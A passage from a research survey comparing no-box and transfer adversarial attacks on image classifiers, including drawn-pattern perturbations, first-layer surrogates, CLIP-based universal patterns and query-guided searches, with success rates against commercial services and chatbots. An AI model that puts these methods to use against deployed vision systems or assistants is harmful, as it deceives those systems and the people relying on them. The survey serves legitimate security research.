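| Jigsaw auto-encoder, 20 pictures | 46.04% | 54.41% |
| Rotation auto-encoder, 20 pictures | 45.35% | 53.43% |
| Prototype auto-encoder, 20 pictures, one decoder | 33.94% | 45.73% |
| Prototype auto-encoder, 20 pictures, 20 decoders | 31.26% | 43.11% |
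| Same-data surrogate, 1.2 million pictures | 36.26% | 39.24% |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prototype attack beat the same-data surrogate on seven of the eight targets. The prototype auto-encoders recognised new pictures with 73.12% accuracy, not much better than the small classifiers. As in Papernot's experiments, a surrogate's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well its attacks transfer.

The prototype attack's win over the same-data surrogate depends on a large budget. It won at 0.1, which is 25.5 levels, well above the 8 or 16 common elsewhere, and Li's group acknowledge that moiré-like patterns may be visible at that size. At 0.08, about 20 levels, the same-data surrogate did better. Reducing the budget raised the targets' accuracy by 12 points under the prototype attack but by only 3 under the same-data attack. The group tested no smaller budgets, but if this trend continues, the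 prototype attack would be far behind at 8 levels.

The same-data surrogate was also at a disadvantage because the researchers ran only the plain iterated sign method on it, although stronger transfer attacks were available. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used one on a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and it fooled nine other networks on 88.84% of pictures with a budget of only 16 levels. Li's same-data attack caused errors on 63.74% of pictures with a budget more than 1.5 times as large. An attacker with a good same-data surrogate is therefore still much better off than one with 20 pictures.

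Those 20 pictures also came from ImageNet and had correct labels. In Suya's terms, they were of the best quality but insufficient in quantity. The experiment does not show how an auto-encoder would do with 20 pictures from a different source.

Li's group then attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service, using surrogates that each learned from ten photographs of two people. The service named everyone correctly in the unaltered photographs, but the attack reduced its accuracy to 15.40% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Attacks computed on ArcFace, a face-recognition network trained on millions of faces, reduced it to 14.29%. The gap was wider at the smaller budget of 0.08, where accuracy was 33.67% under the prototype attack and 21.85% under the ArcFace attack. Even then, the prototype attack caused a two-thirds error rate without any queries, which is a serious result for a working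 commercial system.

Independent checks of the prototype attack are scarce. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and another 2022 paper, by Zhang's group, compare their own attacks with it, but the figures for it in their main comparisons match Li's published ones almost to the last digit, so they are evidently copies. Sun's group also report one result that seems to come from a new run. On an ordinary ResNet-50 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prototype attack clearly works too, but it left 24.53% accuracy, compared with 8.20% for a surrogate trained on the full training set.

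*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) used the prototype attack as one of three no-query attacks on a face-matching system, testing it on Color FERET, a collection of face photographs. The method was therefore still in use as a benchmark six years after its publication, but this study did not repeat the ImageNet test. Li's group found that ordinary adversarial training does not make a target secure against the attack.

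### Attacking only the first layer

Sun and colleagues kept the ordinary classifier but used only its first layer, because a small dataset can train that layer well. Its small filters detect edges, colours and simple textures. In a standard ResNet-18, this layer has 9,408 weights and applies its filters at 12,544 positions in each picture, so a thousand pictures provide over 12 million examples of small patches. The last layer has to learn to distinguish 1,000 classes, and the same pictures provide only one example of each class.

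The researchers trained a simplified ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet validation images for what they call a lightweight attack. They altered the images heavily and at random during training, which was essential to the attack. The network learned its training set almost perfectly but classified only 2.36% of new images correctly.

To attack a picture $x$, the attacker chooses a guide picture $x_g$ from another class and searches within the perturbation budget for a picture $x'$ whose early features resemble those of the guide. The attack minimises $d(\varphi(x_g), \varphi(x'))$, where $\varphi$ is the early part of the surrogate and $d$ measures the distance between two sets of features.

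The surrogate's first layer still differs somewhat from the target's. Sun's group handle this by treating an error in the weights as a change in the input. Suppose a weight is 2 in the surrogate and 2.2 in the target, and the input value is 0.5. The target computes $2.2 \times 0.5 = 1.1$, which is what the surrogate would compute from an input of 0.55. In general, if $w$ stands for the surrogate's first-layer weights and $w + wA$ for the target's, then

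$$(w + wA)\,x = w\,(x + Ax) .$$

The attacker does not know $A$, and so prepares for the worst small change to either picture:

$$\min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} \;\; \max_{\lVert \Delta_s \rVert \le \tau,\; \lVert \Delta_g \rVert \le \tau} \; d\big(\varphi(x_g + \Delta_g),\, \varphi(x' + \Delta_s)\big) .$$

The inner step looks for the changes $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_g$, of size at most $\tau$, that make the two sets of features as different as possible. The outer step then adjusts $x'$ to keep the features similar despite these changes. Sun and colleagues call this method Error TransFormer. It assumes that a suitable $A$ exists and, in practice, that the effect of $A$ is small.

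The next table gives the average accuracy of seven ImageNet networks. All the rows use PGD as the basic search.

| Attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.99% | 66.99% |
| Surrogate from 1,000 pictures, attacked at its output | 50.31% | 58.8% |
| The same kind of surrogate, attacked at its first layer | 26.69% | 47.58% |
| First layer, with Error TransFormer | 17.37% | 42.61% |
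| Surrogate from 1.2 million pictures, attacked at its output | 14.25% | 23.69% |

The second and third rows are the best evidence for the idea, because they differ mainly in which layer the attack uses. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, using the first layer instead of the output more than doubled the drop in accuracy. The headline claim that 1,000 pictures come within about 3 points of full training data is true at that budget, but at 0.05, or about 13 levels, the difference is 19 points. The full-data surrogate could also do better at the larger budget, since a different transfer method reduced the targets' accuracy to 9.74%.

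The lightweight attack hardly needs class labels. When Sun's group trained the surrogate only to recognise altered copies of the same picture, without any class labels, the targets kept 18.08% accuracy. An attacker who can collect relevant pictures but can't label them could therefore still use the attack. Pictures from another source may also work. A surrogate trained on STL-10, a set of small photographs, left the targets with 15.96% accuracy. The researchers describe these pictures as coming from a different distribution, but STL-10 was itself drawn from ImageNet, so the result is weak evidence that the attack would work with very different pictures.

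The lightweight attack's advantage over the prototype attack is smaller than it looks in the group's own comparison. Accuracy over seven targets was 17.37% after the lightweight attack and 29.29% after the prototype attack, but the targets classified only 66.99% of Sun's unaltered pictures correctly, compared with about 87% of Li's. As a share of the original accuracy, about 26% remains after the lightweight attack and 34% after the prototype attack. The lightweight attacker also had 1,000 pictures in total to learn from, so the comparison does not show which method makes better use of 20 pictures.

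### Patterns drawn without a model

Zhang and colleagues object that even a few relevant pictures may be impossible to collect in some security-sensitive settings. Their attack requires only the picture to be altered. It removes some of the picture's fine detail, such as edges and texture, and adds the fine detail of a drawn pattern:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\, x * G \;+\; \lambda\,(x^p - x^p * G) \,\big) .$$

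$x * G$ is the original picture blurred with a 17-by-17-pixel filter. $x^p$ is the pattern, and subtracting its blurred version leaves only its fine detail. The weight $\lambda$ is 1, and clipping keeps the result within the budget. The best pattern is a set of concentric circles, shrunk and repeated in a six-by-six grid. A standard plotting program can draw the circles.

The group tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet pictures that ten standard networks all classified correctly. With a budget of 25.5 levels, it fooled every network on at least 93.61% of the pictures, and the average was 98.13%. At 16 levels, the average was 88.67%, about the same as for their best transfer attack from an ImageNet surrogate. These rates are remarkable for a few circles, though neither budget is small.

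Most of the effect comes from the pattern, not the blurring. Without blurring, the attack still succeeded on 84.72% of pictures at 16 levels. A likely reason is that, after clipping, blurring makes a difference only where the pattern adds little. Suppose a pixel's value is 120 in the original and 128 after blurring, and the pattern adds 40. The results are 168 with blurring and 160 without, and clipping reduces both to 136.

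Success also depends on the pattern's structure. When Zhang's group replaced the circles with the fine detail of four photographs, two of them richly textured, success at 16 levels was between 26% and 39%. One large set of circles across the whole picture reached 64.76%, and success rose further with smaller, more numerous tiles.

The attack itself uses no model, but the group chose the shape, the number of circles and the tile size by measuring success on the same ten networks. An attacker could copy these settings, but they may not suit a target trained on something else. The group tested them, without retuning, on nine networks that distinguish bird species, car models and types of aircraft. With no knowledge of these networks and a budget of 10 levels, below the usual 16, the attack had an average success rate of 38.85%, ranging from 24.53% to 64.95% across the networks. The budget and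 the task both differed from the ImageNet test, so one can't say how much each contributed to the lower success rate. Results may also differ for medical images, and researchers have tested noise on skin images separately.

### Why patterns beat random noise

Random noise is the natural baseline, because it also needs no model, data or queries. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) compared it with procedural noise, which computer-graphics artists use to generate textures such as clouds or marble from a short formula.

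They used two kinds. For Perlin noise, the program lays a grid over the picture, assigns each grid point a random slope, and blends the slopes smoothly in between. It adds copies at finer scales to obtain a cloudy texture $S(x, y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are now the coordinates of a pixel, and then turns the texture into bands:

$$N(x, y) = \sin\big(2\pi \phi \, S(x, y)\big) .$$

A larger $\phi$ makes the bands thinner and more frequent. Gabor noise is a sum of small striped patches scattered at random over the image. Each kind of noise has only four settings.

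The researchers tested single fixed patterns on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each value by at most 16 levels. Their random noise raises or lowers every value by the full 16 levels. The first column below gives Inception v3's error rate over all pictures, including the 22.3% it misclassifies without any noise. These two rates give a minimum for the share of initially correct pictures that the pattern turned into errors.

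| Pattern, at 16 levels | Error rate, all pictures | Initially correct pictures turned wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 0% |
| Random noise, median pattern | 27.0% | At least 6% |
| Gabor noise, median pattern | 49.1% | At least 34% |
| Perlin noise, median pattern | 57.7% | At least 46% |
| Perlin noise, best of 1,000 patterns | 73.2% | At least 66% |

With the same budget, Zhang's circles fooled the same network on 90.37% of pictures with blurring and 85.86% without. The pictures were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the circles are the stronger pattern.

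Co and colleagues also report much higher figures, up to 98.3%, but these count a picture as fooled if any one of 1,000 patterns works on it. An attacker would need up to 1,000 queries per picture to find that pattern. By a similar count, even random noise fools Inception v3 on 46.8% of pictures when 10,000 patterns are tried. An attacker without queries has to settle for one pattern. They could choose it by testing patterns on public ImageNet networks, because a pattern that was strong on one of the study's five networks was usually strong on the others. However, all five were trained on ImageNet, so this may not help against a target trained on other data.

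Structured perturbations have an advantage because of how filters add up their inputs. If a filter of 7 by 7 pixels has weights that are all +1 or −1, a perturbation whose signs match those of the weights changes the filter's output by $49\varepsilon$. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is $\sqrt{49}\,\varepsilon = 7\varepsilon$. A drawn pattern will not match exactly, but many filters in the early layers respond to edges and stripes, and a repeating pattern has these all over the picture. Zhang's group confirmed the effect of regularity by showing that noise that gave every value in a row the same random sign fooled the networks more often than noise with a separate random sign for each value.

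It is less clear whether the networks are vulnerable to fine detail itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that they are, because three quarters of the early feature maps they examined in Inception v3 responded more to fine detail than to plain areas. But Co and colleagues found that thin, frequent bands made Perlin noise a stronger attack and Gabor noise a weaker one. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes the relationship between frequency and adversarial examples as still uncertain, and finds the most effective perturbations in the finer parts of the low-frequency bands. Researchers seem to understand only partly why regular patterns fool these networks. *Almost for Free* (2026) continues this line of work by crafting adversarial examples with convolutional image filters.

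### Why these attacks rarely reach a chosen class

An attacker who draws a pattern has little control over the resulting error, because the target assigns the picture to whatever class the pattern resembles. When Zhang's circles made ResNet-152 misclassify a picture, the label was "shower curtain" 75.75% of the time. ImageNet photographs of shower curtains often contain similar repeated circles. On DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, the same circles most often led to other labels, so the attacker could not have predicted the label without knowing the target.

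Procedural noise is even less selective. For about 90% of the Gabor patterns that Co's group tested, the most common wrong label applied to at most 9% of the pictures. A few exceptions push pictures towards classes that are themselves textures. One Gabor pattern sent 37.8% of the pictures it fooled to "window screen", while another of nearly the same strength sent only 6.0% to its most common label, "quilt". An attacker might therefore be able to target a texture class such as "window screen" or "brain coral", but not a class defined by its shape.

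Zhang's group conclude from their tests with photographs that using a picture of the chosen class as the pattern does not work, since even the most effective photograph caused errors of any kind on only 39% of pictures. The lightweight attack imitates a guide picture from another class, but only in its edges, colours and simple textures, which many classes share. A prototype auto-encoder learns two classes, so it could push a picture of a dog towards the lorry class, but the target may still assign it to any of its other 998 classes. Li's and Sun's groups report only how often the targets gave a wrong label.

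## Can a public model built for another task serve as the surrogate?

Anyone can download an ImageNet network, but its 1,000 classes may include none of the classes in the private classifier under attack. The usual attack loss is then of little use, because it measures how well the network recognises classes the target doesn't have. The layers before the class scores are more promising, because those layers detect many of the same patterns even in networks built for different tasks.

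### Why an attack on features can outlast a change of labels

A classifier $f$ consists of layers $\varphi$, which turn a picture $x$ into a list of features, and a final part $h$, called the head, which turns those features into class scores, so that $f(x) = h(\varphi(x))$. The earliest features are edges, colours and simple textures, which appear in nearly every photograph, so training on birds leads to similar early filters as training on lorries. Later layers combine these patterns into parts of particular objects, and the head depends entirely on the list of classes.

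An attack on $\varphi$ never uses that list. Suppose a public and a private classifier use the same two features, and a perturbation changes a photograph's feature values from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The public classifier subtracts the second value from the first, so its score goes from 2 to −2. The private classifier doubles the first value before subtracting, so its score goes from 5 to −1. Both scores change sign, although the attacker used neither head. But a classifier that adds the two values gets 4 both times, so its answer doesn't change. The attacker can only make large changes to the features and hope that some of them affect the target's output.

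A real target also has its own version of $\varphi$, which presumably resembles the surrogate's less in the later layers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, therefore attack a middle layer of a public network. They cite experiments by Yosinski and co-workers (2014) to support the view that such layers extract general features, and they warn that a loss on the final layer may fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate's own task. Their method builds on an earlier attack that used the class scores.

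### A generator trained on paintings and X-rays

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator that takes a picture and returns an altered copy, clipped to the perturbation budget. During training, a fixed public classifier scores both the original and the altered picture, and only the generator's parameters change. The training pictures need no labels, because the classifier's prediction for the original serves as the class $y$. After training, the generator needs one pass per picture, while PGD repeats its many steps for each one.

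The loss compares the two sets of scores. If $a_k$ is the classifier's logit (raw score) for class $k$ on the original and $a'_k$ its logit on the altered copy, the generator learns to maximise

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{\,a'_k - a_k}} .$$

Suppose a classifier's logits for dog, cat and car are 6, 1 and 0 on a picture of a dog, and the generator changes them to 5, 4 and 0. The classifier still outputs "dog", and the ordinary loss is only 0.32. Naseer's group use a relativistic loss, which is computed from the changes in the logits (−1, 3 and 0) and comes to 4.07. The magnitude of its slope with respect to the dog logit is 0.98, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary loss, so the generator gets a stronger signal for its next update. When the group trained a generator on paintings against a ResNet-152, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four other ImageNet networks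 by 7 to 9 percentage points.

Their best-known claim is that a generator trained on paintings, comics or medical scans can fool ImageNet classifiers about 99% of the time with a budget of 10 levels. In the tests behind that figure, only the training pictures came from outside ImageNet. The classifier that guided the training was an ImageNet network, often closely related to the target. For example, a generator trained on paintings with a VGG-16 fooled a VGG-19 on 98.97% of ImageNet pictures but a ResNet-152 on only 47.90%. When the generator was trained on ImageNet pictures instead, the rates were 99.44% and 52.64%. In this example, changing the training pictures shifted the rate by at most 5 points, while changing the target shifted it by about 50.

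Naseer and colleagues also ran a much harder test in which the surrogate classifier, too, came from another domain. They attacked ImageNet networks using ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The table gives the fooling rates.

| Pictures used to train the generator | VGG-19, 10 levels | ResNet-50, 10 levels | VGG-19, 16 levels | ResNet-50, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
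| None (Gaussian noise) | 23.59% | 18.06% | 33.80% | 25.76% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 62.14% | 34.49% |
| Paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 66.52% | 47.51% |
| Comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 67.75% | 51.78% |

When the pictures were chest X-rays and the classifier was trained on chest X-rays, an attack with a budget of 10 levels fooled the ResNet-50 only 4 percentage points more often than noise did. The paper's conclusion cites fooling rates of about 88% and 72%, but these require a budget of 32 levels. At that budget, noise alone fools the VGG-19 on 61% of pictures and the ResNet-50 on 47%.

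Noise is also a weak baseline. The drawn circles from the last section fooled ImageNet networks on nearly 89% of pictures at 16 levels without any surrogate, though the circles were tuned on those networks. An attacker therefore seems to gain little from a surrogate as narrow and remote as ChexNet.

### From ImageNet to other tasks

Zhang, Li and their co-authors start from the other side. Their attacker has all of ImageNet and its public networks but knows nothing about the target's data, classes or design, and cannot query it. They kept the architecture of Naseer's generator but dropped the class scores from the loss. Their generator $G_\theta$ learns to make the features of the altered picture point in a different direction from those of the original:

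$$\min_\theta \; \cos\big(\varphi(G_\theta(x)),\, \varphi(x)\big) .$$

In the two-feature example, changing (3, 1) to (1, 3) lowers this cosine from 1 to 0.6. For a VGG-16, $\varphi$ ends at the third of the network's five pooling layers. The researchers trained each generator for one pass over ImageNet's 1.2 million training images.

They also tested two additions, each meant to reduce a particular mismatch. One deals with differences in brightness and contrast, which can be large. The spread of pixel values in ImageNet, for instance, is about twice that in SVHN, the photographed house numbers. During training, the researchers therefore rescale each picture at random before it reaches the surrogate:

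$$x \;\to\; \sigma \cdot \frac{x - \mu'}{\sigma'} + \mu .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation, while $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ vary randomly around 0.50 and 0.75. Since $\sigma$ is about 0.225, this typically reduces the contrast to about 30% of the original.

The other addition averages the surrogate's feature maps and uses the result to weight positions in the picture, so that the generator concentrates on those where many of the maps respond. Some of a VGG-16's feature maps pick out a bird well even though the network was never trained on the bird dataset, but others respond to the wrong places. Averaging all the maps cancels some of these errors.

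Zhang's group tested the attack on seven datasets with a budget of 10 levels. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN contain small images. The other three require finer distinctions, between 200 bird species, 196 car models or 100 types of aircraft, and the group attacked three networks for each. The table shows the networks' accuracy after attacks computed on a VGG-16.

| Target's task | No attack | PGD | Feature generator | With random rescaling |
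|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 79.63% | 57.38% | 52.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.27% | 48.02% | 22.47% | 20.82% |
| STL-10 | 77.59% | 74.32% | 69.45% | 67.55% |
| SVHN | 96.03% | 94.66% | 90.44% | 88.03% |
| Birds, cars and aircraft (nine networks) | 90.85% | 84.30% | 51.07% | 43.17% |

Attacking features clearly works better than running PGD on the class scores of a mismatched network. The feature generator also left a lower average accuracy than Naseer's on the four small-picture tasks, 59.94% against 65.97%. Weighting by position made almost no difference on those tasks, but on birds, cars and aircraft it reduced the remaining accuracy from 51.07% to 40.65%. With a DenseNet-169 as the surrogate and the same weighting, accuracy fell to 20.75%, so at least 77% of the pictures that these networks had classified correctly became errors. The drawn circles had reached only about 39% on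 the same kinds of task at the same budget, so using a public model improves on a fixed pattern here.

The reason the results differ so much between tasks is less clear. House numbers look little like ImageNet photographs, which may explain why the SVHN classifier lost only 8 points, but the STL-10 classifier lost only 10 even though its images were drawn from ImageNet. The bird, car and aircraft pictures are much larger than the others, at 448 by 448 pixels, which may help the attack. Another possible reason is that their classifiers were fine-tuned from ImageNet networks, as such classifiers usually are, and so inherited many of their features from models trained on the attacker's own data.

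All these attacks are untargeted. The loss pushes the features away from their original direction but not towards those of any particular class, so the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives.

### Turning CLIP into a surrogate with class names

A general model can supply the missing classes. CLIP is a public model trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. Its image encoder $E_I$ and text encoder $E_T$ turn a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the phrase describes the picture. To classify a picture, an attacker compares its list with those for phrases such as "a photo of a hen" and "a photo of a partridge" and picks the closest. CLIP therefore needs only a list of class names to work as a classifier for a task it was never specifically trained on.

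*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents UnivIntruder, a targeted attack that uses CLIP as the surrogate. It produces a universal perturbation that should make the target model assign many different pictures to one chosen class. Besides CLIP, the attacker needs the target's class names, its input resolution and a public set of labelled pictures, which can show different things from the target's training data.

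Those unrelated pictures can mislead the attack. If all of them have a blue tint, the perturbation may learn to correct for the tint, which wastes part of the budget on pictures without one. UnivIntruder therefore works with differences between features. For a public picture $x$ with label $y$, the perturbed copy $\hat x$ and the chosen class $t$, it computes

$$D_x = E_I(\hat x) - E_I(x), \qquad D_t = E_T(t) - E_T(y) .$$

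The tint affects $\hat x$ and $x$ alike, so the subtraction removes most of it, provided that it shifts both sets of features by about the same amount. $D_t$ is the direction from the picture's real label to the chosen one, for example from "lorry" to "hen". The attack computes a similar direction $D_j$ for every other class name of the target and minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(D_x, D_t)}}{e^{\cos(D_x, D_t)} + \sum_j e^{\cos(D_x, D_j)}} .$$

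The perturbation must therefore move the picture towards "hen" more than towards "partridge" or any other class on the list.

A pattern that works on CLIP may depend on quirks of that model. To limit this, UnivIntruder randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and flips each perturbed picture and blanks out three rectangles before passing it to CLIP. A pattern gets a low loss only if it still works after these changes.

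Xu and his co-authors report testing the attack on 85 networks. The unrelated pictures came from Tiny-ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and from the larger ImageNet-21K for ImageNet, after the researchers removed all the classes that the target models were trained to recognize. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, the pattern made the target models assign up to 99.4% of pictures to the chosen class on CIFAR-10 and up to 85.1% on ImageNet.

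These results are for the most vulnerable single networks. The averages were 96.5% for CIFAR-10 and 67.1% for ImageNet. The budget of 32 levels is also twice the usual 16, and participants in a small study could see most of the patterns at 32. When Xu and colleagues halved the budget, success on CIFAR-10 fell to 71.1%.

The next table shows the targeted success rate on ImageNet by type of network, with "hen" as the chosen class. For comparison, it includes CGNC, a 2024 attack that trains a generator for chosen classes. The surrogate for CGNC here is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the same data as the target networks.

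| Target networks | UnivIntruder, 32/255 | CGNC, 32/255 | UnivIntruder, 16/255 | CGNC, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.2% | 80.9% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| VGG | 65.8% | 80.8% | 30.6% | 42.8% |
| MobileNet | 85.1% | 85.0% | 49.4% | 41.0% |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4% | 56.9% | 32.9% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet | 80.1% | 88.4% | 38.1% | 50.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 63.4% | 27.5% | 14.1% | 3.7% |
| Swin transformer | 40.8% | 49.1% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
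| Average | 69.7% | 66.9% | 30.4% | 28.5% |

On average, an attacker with CLIP did as well as one with a same-data surrogate. That is a strong result for a targeted attack with one fixed pattern, although 30% success at the smaller budget is far from reliable. Success also varied by target class. At 32/255, it averaged between 64% and 70% for hen, amphibious vehicle, jeans and sombrero, but only 23% for Labrador retriever. This may be partly because ImageNet has many other dog breeds, although Xu's group attribute the hard cases to features that are difficult to imitate.

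UnivIntruder's success depends on more than using CLIP as the surrogate. With the same surrogate, CGNC averaged 28.2% success at 32/255, and two attacks that optimise each picture separately averaged 9.4% and 11.2%. UnivIntruder also depends heavily on the random transformations, without which its success on four types of ImageNet network was between 0.4% and 11.5%. Using plain features instead of feature differences lowered success by 11 to 21 points on ImageNet but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

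### What the attacker must know, and what CLIP must have seen

UnivIntruder assumes that the attacker knows all the class names, but they can be approximate. Replacing the names with rough equivalents, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", lowered success by at most about 5 points. When the attack used only the target class's name, success on ImageNet fell to between 14% and 25%. A private system's class names may be public, as when a product advertises which diseases it detects, or the attacker may have to guess them.

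The attack also assumes, less obviously, that CLIP was trained on images like the target's. The attack never uses the target's dataset, but the version of CLIP that Xu's group used was trained on LAION-2B, which contains about two billion captioned pictures from the web. Hens, ships and sombreros must appear there very often, so the attacker in effect benefits from matching data that someone else collected. For a subject that rarely appears on the web with an informative caption, CLIP may have no useful features, and the class names would then be of little help.

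Faces test this weakness because CLIP can infer little about a person's appearance from their name. Xu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that recognises 83 celebrities, and replaced the names with the average features of a few photographs. One photograph per person worked better than the name, and four raised the success rate above 90%. The unrelated pictures were faces of other people. The attack also warped the pattern to fit each face. However, the photographs came from the target's own training set, and using four per celebrity required 332 in total. The result is good for an attacker with a small amount of matching data, but it does not apply to one who has none.

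At a perturbation size of 16/255, a pattern meant to make pictures register as "hen" succeeded on 53% to 84% of those submitted to four commercial image-search services and 54% to 80% of those shown to three chatbots. These figures count as successes search results showing similar objects or other birds, and chatbot answers that named both the hen and the real subject.

### When the target descends from a public model

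The mismatch is smaller if the owner built the private classifier by fine-tuning a public model. If the owner kept the public layers $\varphi$ unchanged and trained only a new head, the attacker can download $\varphi$ and compute its gradients exactly, and only the head remains unknown.

In this case the attacker can target a chosen class without knowing the head. They take an example picture $x_t$ of that class and change $x$ until $\varphi(x')$ resembles $\varphi(x_t)$. If the features were identical, every head would produce the same output for both pictures. The budget normally prevents an exact match, so a head that depends on the remaining differences can still classify them differently.

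Most owners who fine-tune a public model also let its earlier layers change. The model's features then drift from those of the original, so the attacker's gradients become less accurate. The attacker also has to find out or guess which public model the owner started from.

Xu's group illustrated how much a shared encoder can matter by testing AdvEmbed, a 2024 attack that matches the features of a public encoder. It succeeded on BindDiffusion and PandaGPT, whose encoder was aligned with the attacker's, and failed on DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o. The group used only a few pictures and gave no success rate, so the results are weak evidence of how often such attacks work.

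UnivIntruder's CIFAR-100 experiments included fine-tuned targets, although the surrogate was CLIP rather than the models those targets were fine-tuned from. The researchers made the transformer targets by fine-tuning public pretrained models for seven epochs (passes through the training data), but downloaded the convolutional targets as ready-made CIFAR-100 classifiers. When the attacker's chosen class was "bicycle", the attack worked well on both kinds. For "road", which was harder, it succeeded on 93.1% of pictures for the fine-tuned ViTs and 87.1% for the fine-tuned Swin transformers, but on only 14.6% to 26.5% for the five families of convolutional networks. For "cup", the rates were 97.9% for the ViTs and 96.3% for the Swin transformers, compared with 64% to 80% for the convolutional networks.

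One plausible explanation is that the fine-tuned targets kept general features from their earlier training that are similar to CLIP's. The targets' architecture does not easily explain the difference, because the transformers were the hardest networks to fool on ImageNet. But the two groups may also have differed in input size and other training details. A proper test would compare two copies of the same network, one fine-tuned and one trained from scratch.

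### Guiding queries with a mismatched model

If the attacker can query the target, a poor surrogate is still useful when it gives the search a better starting point or better directions than chance, even if the examples it produces don't fool the target by themselves. The attacker can use the target's responses to correct the surrogate's mistakes.

Xu and his co-authors used UnivIntruder's pattern as the first guess for the label-only attack Sign Flip. Against an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, this cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700, which is still a long search.

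*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a mismatched model to choose which directions an attack tries. HopSkipJump and similar attacks draw their random steps from the whole space of pixel values, where nearly all directions are useless. An attacker who knew a much smaller set of directions that usually matter would learn more from each query.

Mathematics gives a reason to expect that few directions matter. For any picture, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores. A classifier for 200 bird species has 200 class-score gradients, so its loss gradient lies in a space of at most 200 dimensions, even though the picture has 150,528 values. Liu's group prove this and therefore call perturbations "low-rank". However, an attacker can't locate the small space from the proof, and the space changes from picture to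 picture. The researchers hypothesize that different pictures and different models have similar spaces, and they test this by experiment.

To learn the directions, the attacker goes through the following steps:

1. Compute the gradients of a public reference model on a set of auxiliary pictures.
2. Make a second version of each gradient that emphasises the parts of the picture that mattered most to the reference model's decision. Standard explanation tools such as Grad-CAM supply the weights.
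3. Train an auto-encoder to compress both versions into a short code and rebuild them from it.
4. During the attack, draw random codes and let the decoder turn each one into a full-sized direction for the next query.

The decoded directions replace the random ones that HopSkipJump uses to estimate which way the boundary faces. The rest of the attack stays the same, so the method also works with other attacks that use random directions.

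By a rough calculation, if the gradient lay entirely within a known space of 9,000 dimensions, drawing random directions from that space would raise their typical cosine with the gradient from 0.0026 to about 0.0105, and the attacker would need about 17 times fewer of them for an equally good estimate. But if the space misses most of the gradient, no number of queries can recover the missing part. The choice of space mattered a lot in Liu and colleagues' experiments. When they replaced the auto-encoder with principal component analysis, a standard linear method, and kept 9,024 dimensions, the attack was hardly better than without guidance.

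The tests with dissimilar auxiliary pictures are the most relevant to an attacker without matching data. The target was a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained from scratch to recognise bird species. The reference model was a DenseNet-121, and the query attack was HopSkipJump with label-only feedback. The table gives the median length of the smallest perturbation found and the target's accuracy under perturbations of length up to 2. A perturbation of length 2 spread evenly over a picture changes each value by about 1.3 levels.

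| Auxiliary pictures | Median length | Accuracy left at length 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unguided attack) | 1.81 | 45% |
| ImageNet | 0.58 | 10% |
| Caltech-101 (general objects) | 0.64 | 13% |
| Celebrity faces | 0.75 | 19% |
| Cars | 0.79 | 20% |

Even using pictures of faces or cars more than halved the perturbation needed to fool a bird classifier. The set doesn't need to be large either. With 1,000 ImageNet pictures instead of 9,000, the median perturbation length was 0.72.

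"Dissimilar" describes the pictures better than the model, though. Public DenseNet-121 networks are usually trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so the reference model had probably learned about birds even when the auxiliary pictures showed only cars. Similarly, in Naseer's experiments, paintings worked well as long as an ImageNet classifier guided the generator. An attacker whose target has an unusual subject would learn more from a test in which the reference model is as unrelated to the target's subject as the pictures are.

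The gain also depends strongly on the target. For a car-model classifier trained from scratch, guidance from ImageNet pictures shortened the median perturbation only from 3.84 to 3.40. Liu's group suggest that the bird classifier relies on a narrower set of features, which makes its useful directions easier to capture. Each test used 100 pictures from 20 classes, so small differences between methods may be due to chance, but the difference between birds and cars is too large to be explained that way.

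Liu and colleagues also attacked versions of both classifiers that they had fine-tuned from ImageNet models, which is close to the missing comparison between fine-tuned and freshly trained targets. Guidance shortened the median perturbation by 69% for birds (from 2.64 to 0.82) and 15% for cars (from 2.94 to 2.51), compared with 68% and 11% for the versions trained from scratch. Sharing ImageNet as a training source therefore made almost no difference to this attack. However, the targets were not fine-tuned from the reference model itself, and an attacker who used the model they were fine-tuned from might gain more. On the fine-tuned bird classifier, the unguided attack needed about 10,000 queries to reduce accuracy to 66% at a perturbation length of 2, while the guided attack needed fewer than 1,000.

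## How exposed are private medical diagnosis systems?

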